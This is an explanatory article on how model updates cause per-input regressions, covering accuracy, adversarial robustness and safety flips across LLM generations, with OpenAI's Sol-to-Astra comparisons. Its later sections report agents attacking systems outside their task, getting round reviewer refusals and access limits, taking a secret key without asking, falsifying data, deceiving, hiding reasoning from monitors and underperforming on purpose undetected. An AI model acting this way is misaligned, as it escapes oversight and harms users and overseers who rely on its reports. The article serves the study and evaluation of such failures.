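| Questions and passages, ELECTRA | 2.82% | 0.98% | 0.81% | 92.90% → 92.98% |

Gated fusion reduced negative flips by 62% on average. It repaired 69.9% of them but added new ones equal to 7.9% of the original number. Most of the benefit came from including the old model, since a fixed mixture of the old and new models achieved at least 80% of gated fusion's reduction in five of the six rows. In the sixth, the paraphrase task with ELECTRA, the gap between the two methods is about four sentence pairs.

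Since accuracy barely changed, the gate must also have prevented some positive flips. For film reviews with BERT-large, positive flips fell from 3.30% to 1.83%, calculated by subtraction. The gate blocked about one correction for every new error it prevented. That is better than choosing at random, but it is only worthwhile if the owner considers new errors worse than old ones.

### Updating stored predictions

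Some systems have already stored the old model's answers and don't need to run it again. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, consider the owner of a huge photo collection in which every picture has a stored label that nobody has checked. Whenever a better classifier comes out, the owner must decide which pictures to run through it and when to accept its answer. Their method works as follows:

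1. Give each picture a probability for every class, equal at the start.
2. When a classifier labels the picture, multiply each class's probability by how often that classifier gives this label to pictures of that class. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. The rates come from a separate labelled test.
3. When a new classifier arrives, run it only on the pictures whose probabilities are most uncertain, up to a chosen budget.
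4. Replace the stored label only if the new label is more probable by a factor greater than the cost ratio, which is the harm of a negative flip divided by the benefit of a positive one.

Suppose the only classes are truck and deer. A classifier that is right 70% of the time labels a picture "truck", and a second one, right 80% of the time, labels it "deer". The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for truck and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for deer, so deer is 1.7 times as probable. With a cost ratio of 2, the stored label stays "truck". If a third classifier with 80% accuracy also answers "deer", deer becomes 6.9 times as probable and the label changes. With a cost ratio of 10, the label would still be "truck".

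Träuble and colleagues tested this on 25,000 ImageNet pictures with a series of 17 classifiers. The first classifier labelled 56.5% of the pictures correctly. The table shows the total number of negative flips over the 16 updates, so one picture can count several times.

| Rule for changing a label | Pictures run at each update | Final accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the newest answer | All | 79.2% | 24,214 |
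| Majority vote of all classifiers so far | All | 78.9% | 7,352 |
| Cost ratio of 10 | All | 77.0% | 2,112 |
| Always take the newest answer | Most uncertain 10% | 76.1% | 2,468 |
| Cost ratio of 10 | Most uncertain 10% | 75.2% | 515 |

The most cautious option left about 1,000 more pictures mislabeled at the end than replacing every label at each update, but it avoided nearly 23,700 negative flips along the way. An owner whose users search the collection between updates might well accept the extra errors, but somebody who needs only the final labels would not.

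Caution reduced the accuracy gain more on ObjectNet, a harder collection whose pictures vary more than ImageNet's. Always taking the newest answer raised accuracy from 7.9% to 31.9%, while a cost ratio of 10 and a 10% budget raised it only to 17.2%. The method also assumes that classifiers make independent mistakes on pictures of the same class. But they tend to fail on the same pictures, so the method treats a mistake that several of them share as strong evidence for the wrong answer. Träuble and colleagues accept the assumption as an approximation that keeps the calculation manageable.

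### Whether uncertainty gives flips away

To do better than an even trade, a router has to recognise negative flips without knowing the right answers. Predictions on these pictures tend to be uncertain, but Yan and colleagues found that uncertainty doesn't clearly separate them from the rest. A threshold that caught most of the negative flips would also catch many pictures that the new model gets right, including some positive flips, because uncertain predictions can also change from wrong to right.

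A team can look for inputs at risk before an update by retraining the old model several times and noting the cases on which the versions disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* tested this with equally good versions of a network, using data about income, credit and mortgages. The researchers imitated an update by replacing a model trained on part of the data with one trained on all of it. The cases already noted included 73% to 91% of the changed predictions when the update added about 5% more data, and 44% to 68% when it doubled the data.

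These figures include changes in both directions, so the method identifies fragile predictions but not which version is right about them. A network's own uncertainty tracked the changes well if the network was designed to estimate uncertainty, but in ordinary networks the link varied between datasets. Uncertainty was therefore not a dependable substitute for retraining.

### Signals from one model or from both

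Sheng and Lu tested whether signals available when a language model answers can predict negative flips. They studied five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated Llama 2 to 3 separately as a boundary case because Llama 3 is so much stronger. The six benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Each version answered once with greedy decoding, so some flips may be reversals of near-ties.

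| Signal | Models it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | One | Probability of the chosen option, or average log-probability per token of a written answer |
| Logit margin | One | Gap between the two highest-scoring options |
| Attention entropy | One | How widely the model spreads its attention over the question |
| KL divergence | Both | Difference between the versions' probabilities for options or tokens |
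| Likelihood drift | Both | How much more probable one version finds an answer than the other does |
| Representation drift | Both | Angle between the versions' internal vectors for the same text |

Sheng and Lu scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen input that didn't flip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A signal can score well just by duplicating information already in the new model's confidence, so they also measured each signal's added value. They fitted one simple predictor to confidence alone and another to confidence plus the signal. The added value is the second predictor's gain in AUROC over the first on examples left out of the fitting.

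Sheng and Lu first included only questions the old model had got right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence alone reached 0.82 to 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely improved on it. KL divergence between the option probabilities seemed to add a lot, but Sheng and Lu treated it separately because it directly measures whether the answer changed. When the old answer is known to be right, any different answer is by definition a negative flip.

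For written answers, the table shows the effect of adding likelihood drift, measured on the new model's answer.

| Benchmark | AUROC of confidence | Change with likelihood drift | Updates with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.04 | 2 of 5 |
| MATH | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.01 to +0.08 | 4 of 5 |
| HumanEval | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.11 to +0.22 | 3 of 5 |
| MBPP | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.02 to +0.10 | 4 of 5 |

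Likelihood and KL signals helped most often on harder mathematics and code, but no signal was best on every task or update. Combining several signals that compare both models rarely worked better than using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu suggest that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single choice, which confidence captures, while a fluent program can fail because of a mistake anywhere in it. This explanation is plausible but untested. The HumanEval results are also very uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 negative flips.

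The flips weren't simply the old model's hardest questions either. The old model's low confidence predicted them fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but little better than chance on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64). In the boundary case, the relationship on MMLU-Pro reversed, and flips were more common on questions that Llama 2 had answered confidently.

### What happens without the right answers

In deployment, nobody knows in advance which questions the old model would get right. When Sheng and Lu included all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63.

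The new model's low confidence is a poor guide to which inputs the old model should handle, because it points to errors in general, and the old model gets most of the same inputs wrong. In the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the new model got about 1,690 of the 3,000 questions wrong, but the old one had been right on only 365 of these. Even if a detector found all of the new model's errors, sending a random 300 of them back to the old model would correct only about 65.

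Some signals that compare both models declined less. On MBPP, the score for likelihood drift fell only from 0.74 to 0.72 for Llama, but it fell from 0.75 to 0.63 for the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5.

Sheng and Lu then tried an actual fallback, sending the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old model. They highlight three cases.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught by a signal comparing both models | Flips caught by new-model confidence | Accuracy change with the signal comparing both |
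|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only Gemma showed a clear net gain, and it was tiny in absolute terms. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the percentages imply that the fallback repaired five errors and brought back two. On GSM8K, it repaired 12 and brought back about 16, which is worthwhile only if a new error does at least a third more harm than an old one. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance should expect to do worse. They call the trial a proof of concept and say that real use would need separate calibration.

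### The cost of keeping two models

The choice of signal affects how much computation is needed. If the router uses only the new model's confidence, the old model runs only on the inputs sent back to it. Gated fusion and signals that compare both versions need the old model's output on every input, which roughly doubles the computation when the models are the same size. Many of these signals also require probabilities or internal vectors, which providers of hosted models often don't make available.

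Lai and colleagues suggest storing the old model's logits for inputs it has already seen, to save money. For a new input, the system uses the logits of the most similar stored input. In the film-review update to ELECTRA, storing logits for half of the test inputs gave an NFR of 1.26%, and storing them for three quarters gave 0.99%, compared with 0.71% for running both models. Lai and colleagues argue that flips on unseen inputs matter less because users never saw the old answer, but users may still have learned that the model is good at a certain kind of input.

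A fallback also only postpones the negative flips, because they remain in the new model. When Lai and colleagues removed the old model from a trained gated system, accuracy stayed the same but the NFR returned to about the level of an ordinary update. A team that relies on a hosted model could face this if the provider withdraws the old version. If the team keeps the old version through several updates, it has to maintain and test more combinations and recalibrate the router after each update.

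Keeping the old model in service also keeps its faults. Lai and colleagues warn that their system may inherit social biases and toxic behaviour from the old version. If the inputs that the router sends back to the old model come mostly from one group of users, such as speakers of a less common language, that group will keep seeing the old model's faults after other users have stopped.

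## How robustness and safety behaviour change between versions

An update can keep every correct answer on ordinary test inputs and still make a model easier to attack or more likely to behave harmfully. Testers check for this with altered images, harmful requests and situations that encourage a model to break its instructions. Most published comparisons give one failure rate per version, and only a few track individual inputs across versions.

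### Robustness negative flips

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. With a picture, an attacker may change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount to search for a version that the classifier gets wrong. The robust error is the share of test pictures for which this search succeeds.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) defines a robustness negative flip as an image that the old model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration but the new model misclassifies under at least one. The attacker searches separately against each model, so the alteration that fools the new model may be one that nobody tried on the old model. If the new model misclassifies the unaltered image, it counts as both an ordinary and a robustness negative flip, but such cases were rare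 in the paper's tests.

Testers cannot try every permitted alteration to a picture, so they count a model as resistant if their search finds none that fools it. A stronger search might have found one. Some measured flips may therefore be pictures on which the old model was already vulnerable.

Angioni and colleagues treated each of seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, designed to resist attacks, as a replacement for each of the others. They used 2,000 test pictures and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the pictures were robustness negative flips.

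In one update, the robust error fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. The new model resisted attacks on 7.2% of pictures where the old one had been fooled, but was fooled on 6.3% where the old one had resisted. The relative negative flip rate (NFR) was 27%, about the same as the rate for ordinary accuracy when Yan and colleagues moved from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

### A constraint on lost robustness

To reduce these flips, Angioni and colleagues start from a constrained problem similar to Xie and colleagues' cap on negative flips:

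minimise the error on all examples, subject to (error on examples the old model got right) ≤ ε

For robustness, an example counts as an error if any permitted alteration to it makes the model give a wrong answer. When ε, the tolerance for regressions, is 0, the new model must be correct on every example the old model got right.

A team can only check this condition on its training examples, so Angioni and colleagues ask what it guarantees for new inputs. Suppose that, for every model the team could choose, the error rate on the training examples differs from the true rate by at most *B*. In standard learning theory, *B* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* examples, so four times as much data halves it. The argument then has three steps:

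1. Set the limit on the training examples at ε + *B*, slightly looser than the real target. Every model that truly meets the target also meets this limit, so the limit can't exclude the best one.
2. Choose the model with the lowest training error among those within the limit. Its true error is at most 2*B* higher than that of the best model that truly meets the target.
3. On inputs that the old model got right, its true error is at most ε + 2*B*, where *B* now depends on how many of the training examples the old model got right.

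If the target is 2% and *B* is one percentage point, the training limit is 3% and the true rate is at most 4%. With more data, the rate approaches the target. These results hold with high probability.

The theorem shows that adding the constraint doesn't stop a model from learning or change how fast the error bound shrinks with more data. It doesn't show that a model with few flips exists, or that ordinary training will find it. The constraint limits only the overall rate of flips, so it doesn't protect any particular input from flipping. The proof also assumes that the old model is independent of the new model's training data, which is untrue when both versions learn from the same images. Angioni and colleagues suggest that more complicated mathematics could remove this assumption.

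Their practical method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), replaces the constraint with a penalty. It starts from an improved model that the team already has and fine-tunes it. For each training picture, an attack finds a harmful alteration, and the loss on the altered picture is

γ · *L* + α · *D*(improved model) + β · [old model right] · *D*(old model)

*L* is the usual training loss, and each *D* is the distance between the logits of the new model and those of the model in brackets. The three weights add up to one. RCAT pulls the new model towards the improved model on every picture, but towards the old model only where the old model classifies the altered picture correctly, whereas focal distillation pulls it towards the old model on every picture.

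Angioni and colleagues tested RCAT on ten updates in which the new model did better on both ordinary and altered pictures. They chose the updates with the most robustness negative flips. The table gives averages over the ten, calculated from their results.

| Method | Error on ordinary pictures | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the improved model unchanged | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
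| Focal distillation | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Focal distillation on altered pictures | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| RCAT | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

Of the methods compared, focal distillation prevented the most ordinary negative flips, but it more than tripled the robustness negative flips. In the worst update, it lowered the ordinary NFR from 3.27% to 1.12% and raised the robustness NFR from 5.25% to 40.35%. A team that tested only on unaltered images would have recorded a large improvement. The method trains on unaltered images, so its loss does not reward keeping the improved model's resistance to attacks.

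RCAT avoided this damage, but it barely reduced robustness flips. The average reduction was 0.18 points, or about four of the 2,000 pictures, and the rate rose in three of the ten updates. Its main benefit was removing about a third of the ordinary flips with almost no loss of robustness. That benefit may not come from the old model, because the experiment has no run with the same extra training but without the term for the old model.

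### Safety flips

The definition of a negative flip has to be broader for language models, because a response can be harmful without being wrong. A safety flip is a test case that the old model handles safely and the new one does not. Depending on the test, the safe behaviour may be refusing, giving a harmless answer, or staying within the limits of a task.

As with ordinary negative flips, two failure rates don't fix the number of safety flips, but they do limit it if both versions faced the same cases. The share of safety flips is

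- at least the rise in the failure rate, or zero if the rate fell
- at most the new model's failure rate.

If the failure rate rises from 5% to 12%, between 7% and 12% of the cases are safety flips. If it falls from 12% to 5%, between 0% and 5% are. When models sample their answers, some of the flips will be due to chance.

### The same prompts on two generations

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four commercial models, and later their successors, on the same 726 prompts. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who test systems by attacking them, wrote the prompts to draw out harmful answers. Half the prompts were text only, and half combined text with a picture. Human raters scored the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The attack success rate measures how often a model produced any harmful content.

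| Update | Text prompts | Prompts with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 4.3% → 26.2% | 6.7% → 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | under 3% → about 20% | under 3% → about 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 72% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 32% → 33.5% | 36% → 35.4% |

Ford and colleagues also state an overall change for each family, and these changes don't match the rates. For the GPT models, they report a rise of 8% overall and a fall of 4% on text prompts, although the text rate rose by about 22 points. For Qwen, they report a fall of 5%, although the rates hardly changed. In both sets of figures, the GPT and Claude successors did worse and Pixtral improved, so the direction of change for those three families is more reliable than its size.

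Because the prompts stayed the same, these average rates imply a minimum number of safety flips. If the rates in the table are correct and are shares of prompts, at least a fifth of the prompts produced safety flips when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The minimum for Claude is about 16%. For Pixtral and Qwen, the averages are consistent with anything from almost no safety flips to many.

Refusals complicate the comparison because raters gave them the lowest harm score, the same as a helpful and harmless answer, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Claude's low harm scores came partly from frequent refusals, and the newer GPT and Claude models both refused much less often than the ones they replaced.

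Suppose an old model refuses 90 of 100 prompts and gives harmful answers to 3 of the other 10, while its successor refuses 50 and gives harmful answers to 10 of the other 50. The share of answers that are harmful falls from 30% to 20%, but attack success rises from 3% to 10% because the new model answers five times as many prompts. At least seven prompts are safety flips, which the old model handled safely and the new one doesn't. The drop in refusals helps explain these flips and may have given users more useful answers, but it doesn't make the harmful answers any safer.

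Some of the measured change may come from the test itself, because each model answered each prompt only once and the number of raters fell from 17 to 12 between the two phases.

### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, studied four generations of Google's open Gemma models. An automated search ran three times against each model, building a separate collection of attack prompts each time, and another language model judged the answers. The first version of the paper reported attack success rates of 45.5% for Gemma 2, 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4, but it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, including harmless ones. A revision from November 2026 counts only answers that the judge labelled harmful.

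| Measure | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refused | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmful answer | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Harmful answer, cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmful answer, misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Harmful answer, 400 standard prompts without a search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

On every overall measure, Gemma 3 was the least safe and Gemma 4 the safest. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But with three runs per model, even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10, so Mitra no longer calls the difference statistically significant. Another weakness is that a larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 answers that the judge had labelled harmful, with the poorest agreement on copyright.

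Gemma 4 gave harmful answers less often than Gemma 2 overall, but about three times as often to misinformation prompts. Its rate on these prompts varied widely between runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The main rates can't show safety flips, because each model was tested on different prompts. All four models were also tested on the same 400 standard prompts, and on those the increase from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 implies at least 24 safety flips.

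Mitra also ran each collection of prompts on the other Gemma generations, which comes close to item-level evidence. Prompts collected against Gemma 4 produced harmful answers from Gemma 4 in 12.3% of cases, but from Gemma 3 in at most 6.7%. So Gemma 3 safely handled at least 5.6% of those prompts where Gemma 4 failed, although Gemma 4 is safer on average. By the same calculation, Gemma 2 safely handled at least 25.8% of the prompts collected against Gemma 3 where Gemma 3 failed.

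These replays show that safety flips occurred in both updates, but not how common they are in ordinary use, because the search was designed to keep prompts that worked against the newer model. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images. Mitra suspects that adding image input disturbed the safety training, but can't separate its effect from that of other changes in the data or training.

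### Twelve models from four families

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, asked whether a model's safety or fairness score still holds for the next model of the same name. They tested three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, using three wordings of the instructions. This produced 180 evaluations and 36,000 item-level decisions.

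Benchmark scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. If the true scores had stayed the same and each result were an independent draw, the average change would have been about 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines.

The "nearly half" figure counts declines in truthfulness and fairness as well as safety, so it doesn't mean that safety got worse in half of the updates. On the two safety benchmarks, 7 of 16 changes were declines, but the average change was a gain of nearly 3 points per generation. Truthfulness fell by an average of 3.1 points.

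Several features of the test could exaggerate the changes between versions. Fan and colleagues stopped each answer after 64 tokens, although one of the three instructions asked the model to reason before answering, so a newer model that reasons at greater length might be cut off before it answers. This may have contributed to Qwen's fall from 51.3% to 24.7% on truthfulness, but the published scores combine all three instructions, so this can't be checked from them. The two safety benchmarks also use yes-or-no questions with labels derived from simple rules, which makes them only rough substitutes for observing how a model responds to harmful requests.

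The study covers 36,000 decisions but shows only how the averages changed. Fan and colleagues kept the number of correct answers for each evaluation but not the individual results, so nobody can count the safety flips from their data. Because every generation answered the same questions, a drop in score again gives a minimum for the number of negative flips. For example, the 8.7-point drop on one safety benchmark between Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2 means that at least about 9% of the results went from right to wrong.

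### Evidence that safety holds or improves

Other studies find much less deterioration. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost unrelated across the models. One model refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts on a benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones.

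Within a model family, the rates of unsafe answers and of refusals of harmless prompts were fairly stable. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about social groups, Llama models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to fewer than 0.12% of the hateful prompts, while their refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. Qwen models seldom refused harmless prompts in any generation, and their rate of unsafe answers fell slightly from Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5.

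These figures are also averages, but Llama's are low enough to be informative about individual cases. If Llama 3.1 fails on fewer than 0.12% of the hateful prompts, safety flips can't exceed 0.12% either. The rise in refusals means that the newest model refused at least 2% of the harmless prompts that Llama 2 had answered. These refusals make the model less useful to the people who asked, though they don't count as safety flips.

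The finding is consistent with Fan and colleagues' lower scores for Qwen on prompts from the same source, because a model can get worse at classifying hateful statements without becoming more likely to produce them. Fan and colleagues asked models for a verdict, while Al Hasan and Biswas judged the text that models wrote in response.

The evidence for stability has limits. Al Hasan and Biswas compared only a few generations per family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for unsafe answers). Their two judge models often disagreed about which answers were unsafe. The prompts also came from fixed benchmarks, so the results don't cover an attacker who keeps adapting to the new model, as Mitra's search did. Al Hasan and Biswas say they can't tell from their data whether the stability will last if developers change their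 training goals.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models gave safer answers than older ones of comparable size in one part of its test, where users seek approval for something dangerous, such as eating fewer than 1,000 calories a day and being proud of it. Safety improved both from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 and from DeepSeek V3 to its March 2025 update. An answer counted as safe if it warned the user, suggested an alternative or expressed concern. Across the 17 models tested, the share of safe answers ranged from 70% to almost 100%.

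This is also a change in averages. It is good evidence that developers can improve a particular kind of behaviour, and the test covers English, French and Spanish. But the evidence comes from two updates, and the test didn't include attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Le Jeune and colleagues also found that both the older and newer DeepSeek models rejected false claims less often when a user sounded confident, which suggests that progress on one safety property may not extend to others.

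The studies disagree less than they appear to. The more favourable results come mostly from fixed prompts about hateful statements and harmful habits, and the less favourable ones mostly from prompts that people or programs designed to cause failures. The studies also tested different models, so the kind of prompt may not fully explain the difference in results.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

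Newer models can also work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks. Safety then depends on what a model does, including whether it stays within the scope of its task. OpenAI's 2026 releases provide the most detailed published comparison of this behaviour, although OpenAI ran most of the tests itself.

Even identifying the old model takes some care, because two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol carried the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, introduced Sol as the company's flagship. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August updates, described a new version of Sol for ChatGPT, while the July version stayed in use in the coding agent Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, specifies that it compares Astra with the version of Sol available in Codex, Work and the API.

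OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. One of OpenAI's new tests followed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which earlier models misbehaved while working on difficult cybersecurity problems. In these problems, a model must break into a designated target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI selected the hardest problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that was easier to attack but outside the assignment. The test counts how often a model attacks that system.

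According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, while the launch announcement gives 48%. Both give 0% for Astra. The table shows this and other results from the system card. The last column applies the limit above, assuming both models faced the same cases.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Most safety flips possible |
|---|---|---|---|
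| Attacks a system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Looks for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Follows unauthorised instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Receives a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 0.063% |

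Three of these results are zero, so Astra had no safety flips on those test cases, which a better average alone wouldn't show. The results give little evidence about other cases. OpenAI points out that the test with the planted flag covers only two planted systems in unusually difficult problems and doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

The UK's AI Security Institute did find such failures in a different test, which gave Astra simulated cybersecurity problems where it appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the problem, for example by trying to add malicious code to someone else's software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. The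 system card has no figure for Sol on this test, so the result doesn't show safety flips or a change in the average. It does show that a model can have no failures on one test of whether it stays in scope and still fail in 12% of runs on another.

### Why tests built from old failures miss safety flips

Many of OpenAI's tests are poorly suited to finding safety flips because of how it chose the cases. Its benchmark of challenging conversations uses cases where existing models did not yet respond ideally. Its fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards, comes from programs that OpenAI had used to attack earlier models. A case that the old model failed can only stay a failure or become a success, so a test made up of such cases can't reveal safety flips and favours the new model.

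OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also used regression testing to check Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. These tests can detect a safety flip if the developers had already fixed a weakness in Sol and it returned in Astra. They can't reveal attacks that work only on Astra, so OpenAI ran new rounds of automated attacks to look for those.

The simulation of coding work is closer to a test for safety flips. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models write a replacement using simulated tools. A monitoring model then checked the responses for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user or developer intended. It gave serious flags to 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's.

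Both models were given the same tasks, so OpenAI could compare their results task by task, but the system card reports only totals. Anywhere from none to all of Astra's 34 serious flags could be safety flips. Practically all of them would be if the two models' failures were independent, but fewer would be if both models tend to fail on the same few tasks. Some of the flips would also be due to chance, because running Sol a second time would probably not produce the same 73 flags.

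Flags for deception and several other kinds of behaviour were less frequent with Astra than with Sol, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were more frequent. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking. Some tasks therefore received a credential flag with Astra but not with Sol, even though Astra did better overall.

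### Safer actions and less readable reasoning

Before they answer, these models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which monitoring models read to detect bad intentions that the finished work might not reveal. Astra was harder to monitor this way than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour and that Astra had more control over what it wrote there. Telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to write much less, which sometimes let it escape detection. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

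These results also describe a change in averages. They weaken the evidence from the coding simulation, because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour there by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, serious flags could have dropped from 73 to 34 partly because the monitor missed some failures. The test with the planted flag is probably less affected, since an attack on another system is visible in the model's actions.

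In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning also mentioned that it might be in a test more often than Sol's did, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, but the check can only detect awareness that appears in the written reasoning.

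The safety lab Apollo Research reached a more cautious conclusion from its own tests of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in about half of all samples across Apollo's evaluations. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned.

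Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted one person who works on monitoring at OpenAI as "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. This is one person's suspicion and not a measurement. The UK institute found no sabotage of safety research in its own simulated tests.

### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

The improvement did not carry over to the next version. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Moon (2026) cites a similar account from *The New York Times* in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

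OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model did badly on alignment tests and was more inclined than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its limits to finish a task.

This account describes worse averages but doesn't identify which cases changed. If the versions were run on the same tests, a higher failure rate means some cases were safety flips. The account also concerns honesty towards users and staying within scope, the two kinds of behaviour on which OpenAI had reported some of GPT-6 Astra's clearest gains over Sol. The poor scores were enough for OpenAI to stop the release.

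## Deciding whether to trust a safety-trained model's successor

A developer has a clear reason to withhold a model that does badly in safety tests, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The decision is harder when a successor does well in its tests. Its developer may then reason as follows:

1. Testers inspected the old model and found it safe.
2. The new model descends from the old one.
3. The new model scores at least as well on the same safety tests.
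4. The new model is therefore safe.

Each step is weaker than it sounds. "Found it safe" means that the testers found few enough failures with the cases, attacks and time they had. Descent can mean anything from a light fine-tuning of the old weights to a new network that the same company trained with similar methods, and even two models fine-tuned from the same weights make different mistakes. The scores in step 3 are averages, which can improve while individual cases get worse. The conclusion also assumes that the new model has no way of failing that the old one lacked, which tests designed for the old model can't establish.

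The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns a version of this reasoning into a rule. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For one type of risk at a time, a signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
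- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially.

The signatory can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires.

The benchmark condition is almost the reverse of step 3. These benchmarks evidently measure capability, so a high score counts against a model. Most successors are more capable than the models they replace, so few would qualify. The rule is better suited to smaller versions of an assessed model. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer showed that Opus was safe and gave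 the other two similar safeguards, it would have little more to do for them.

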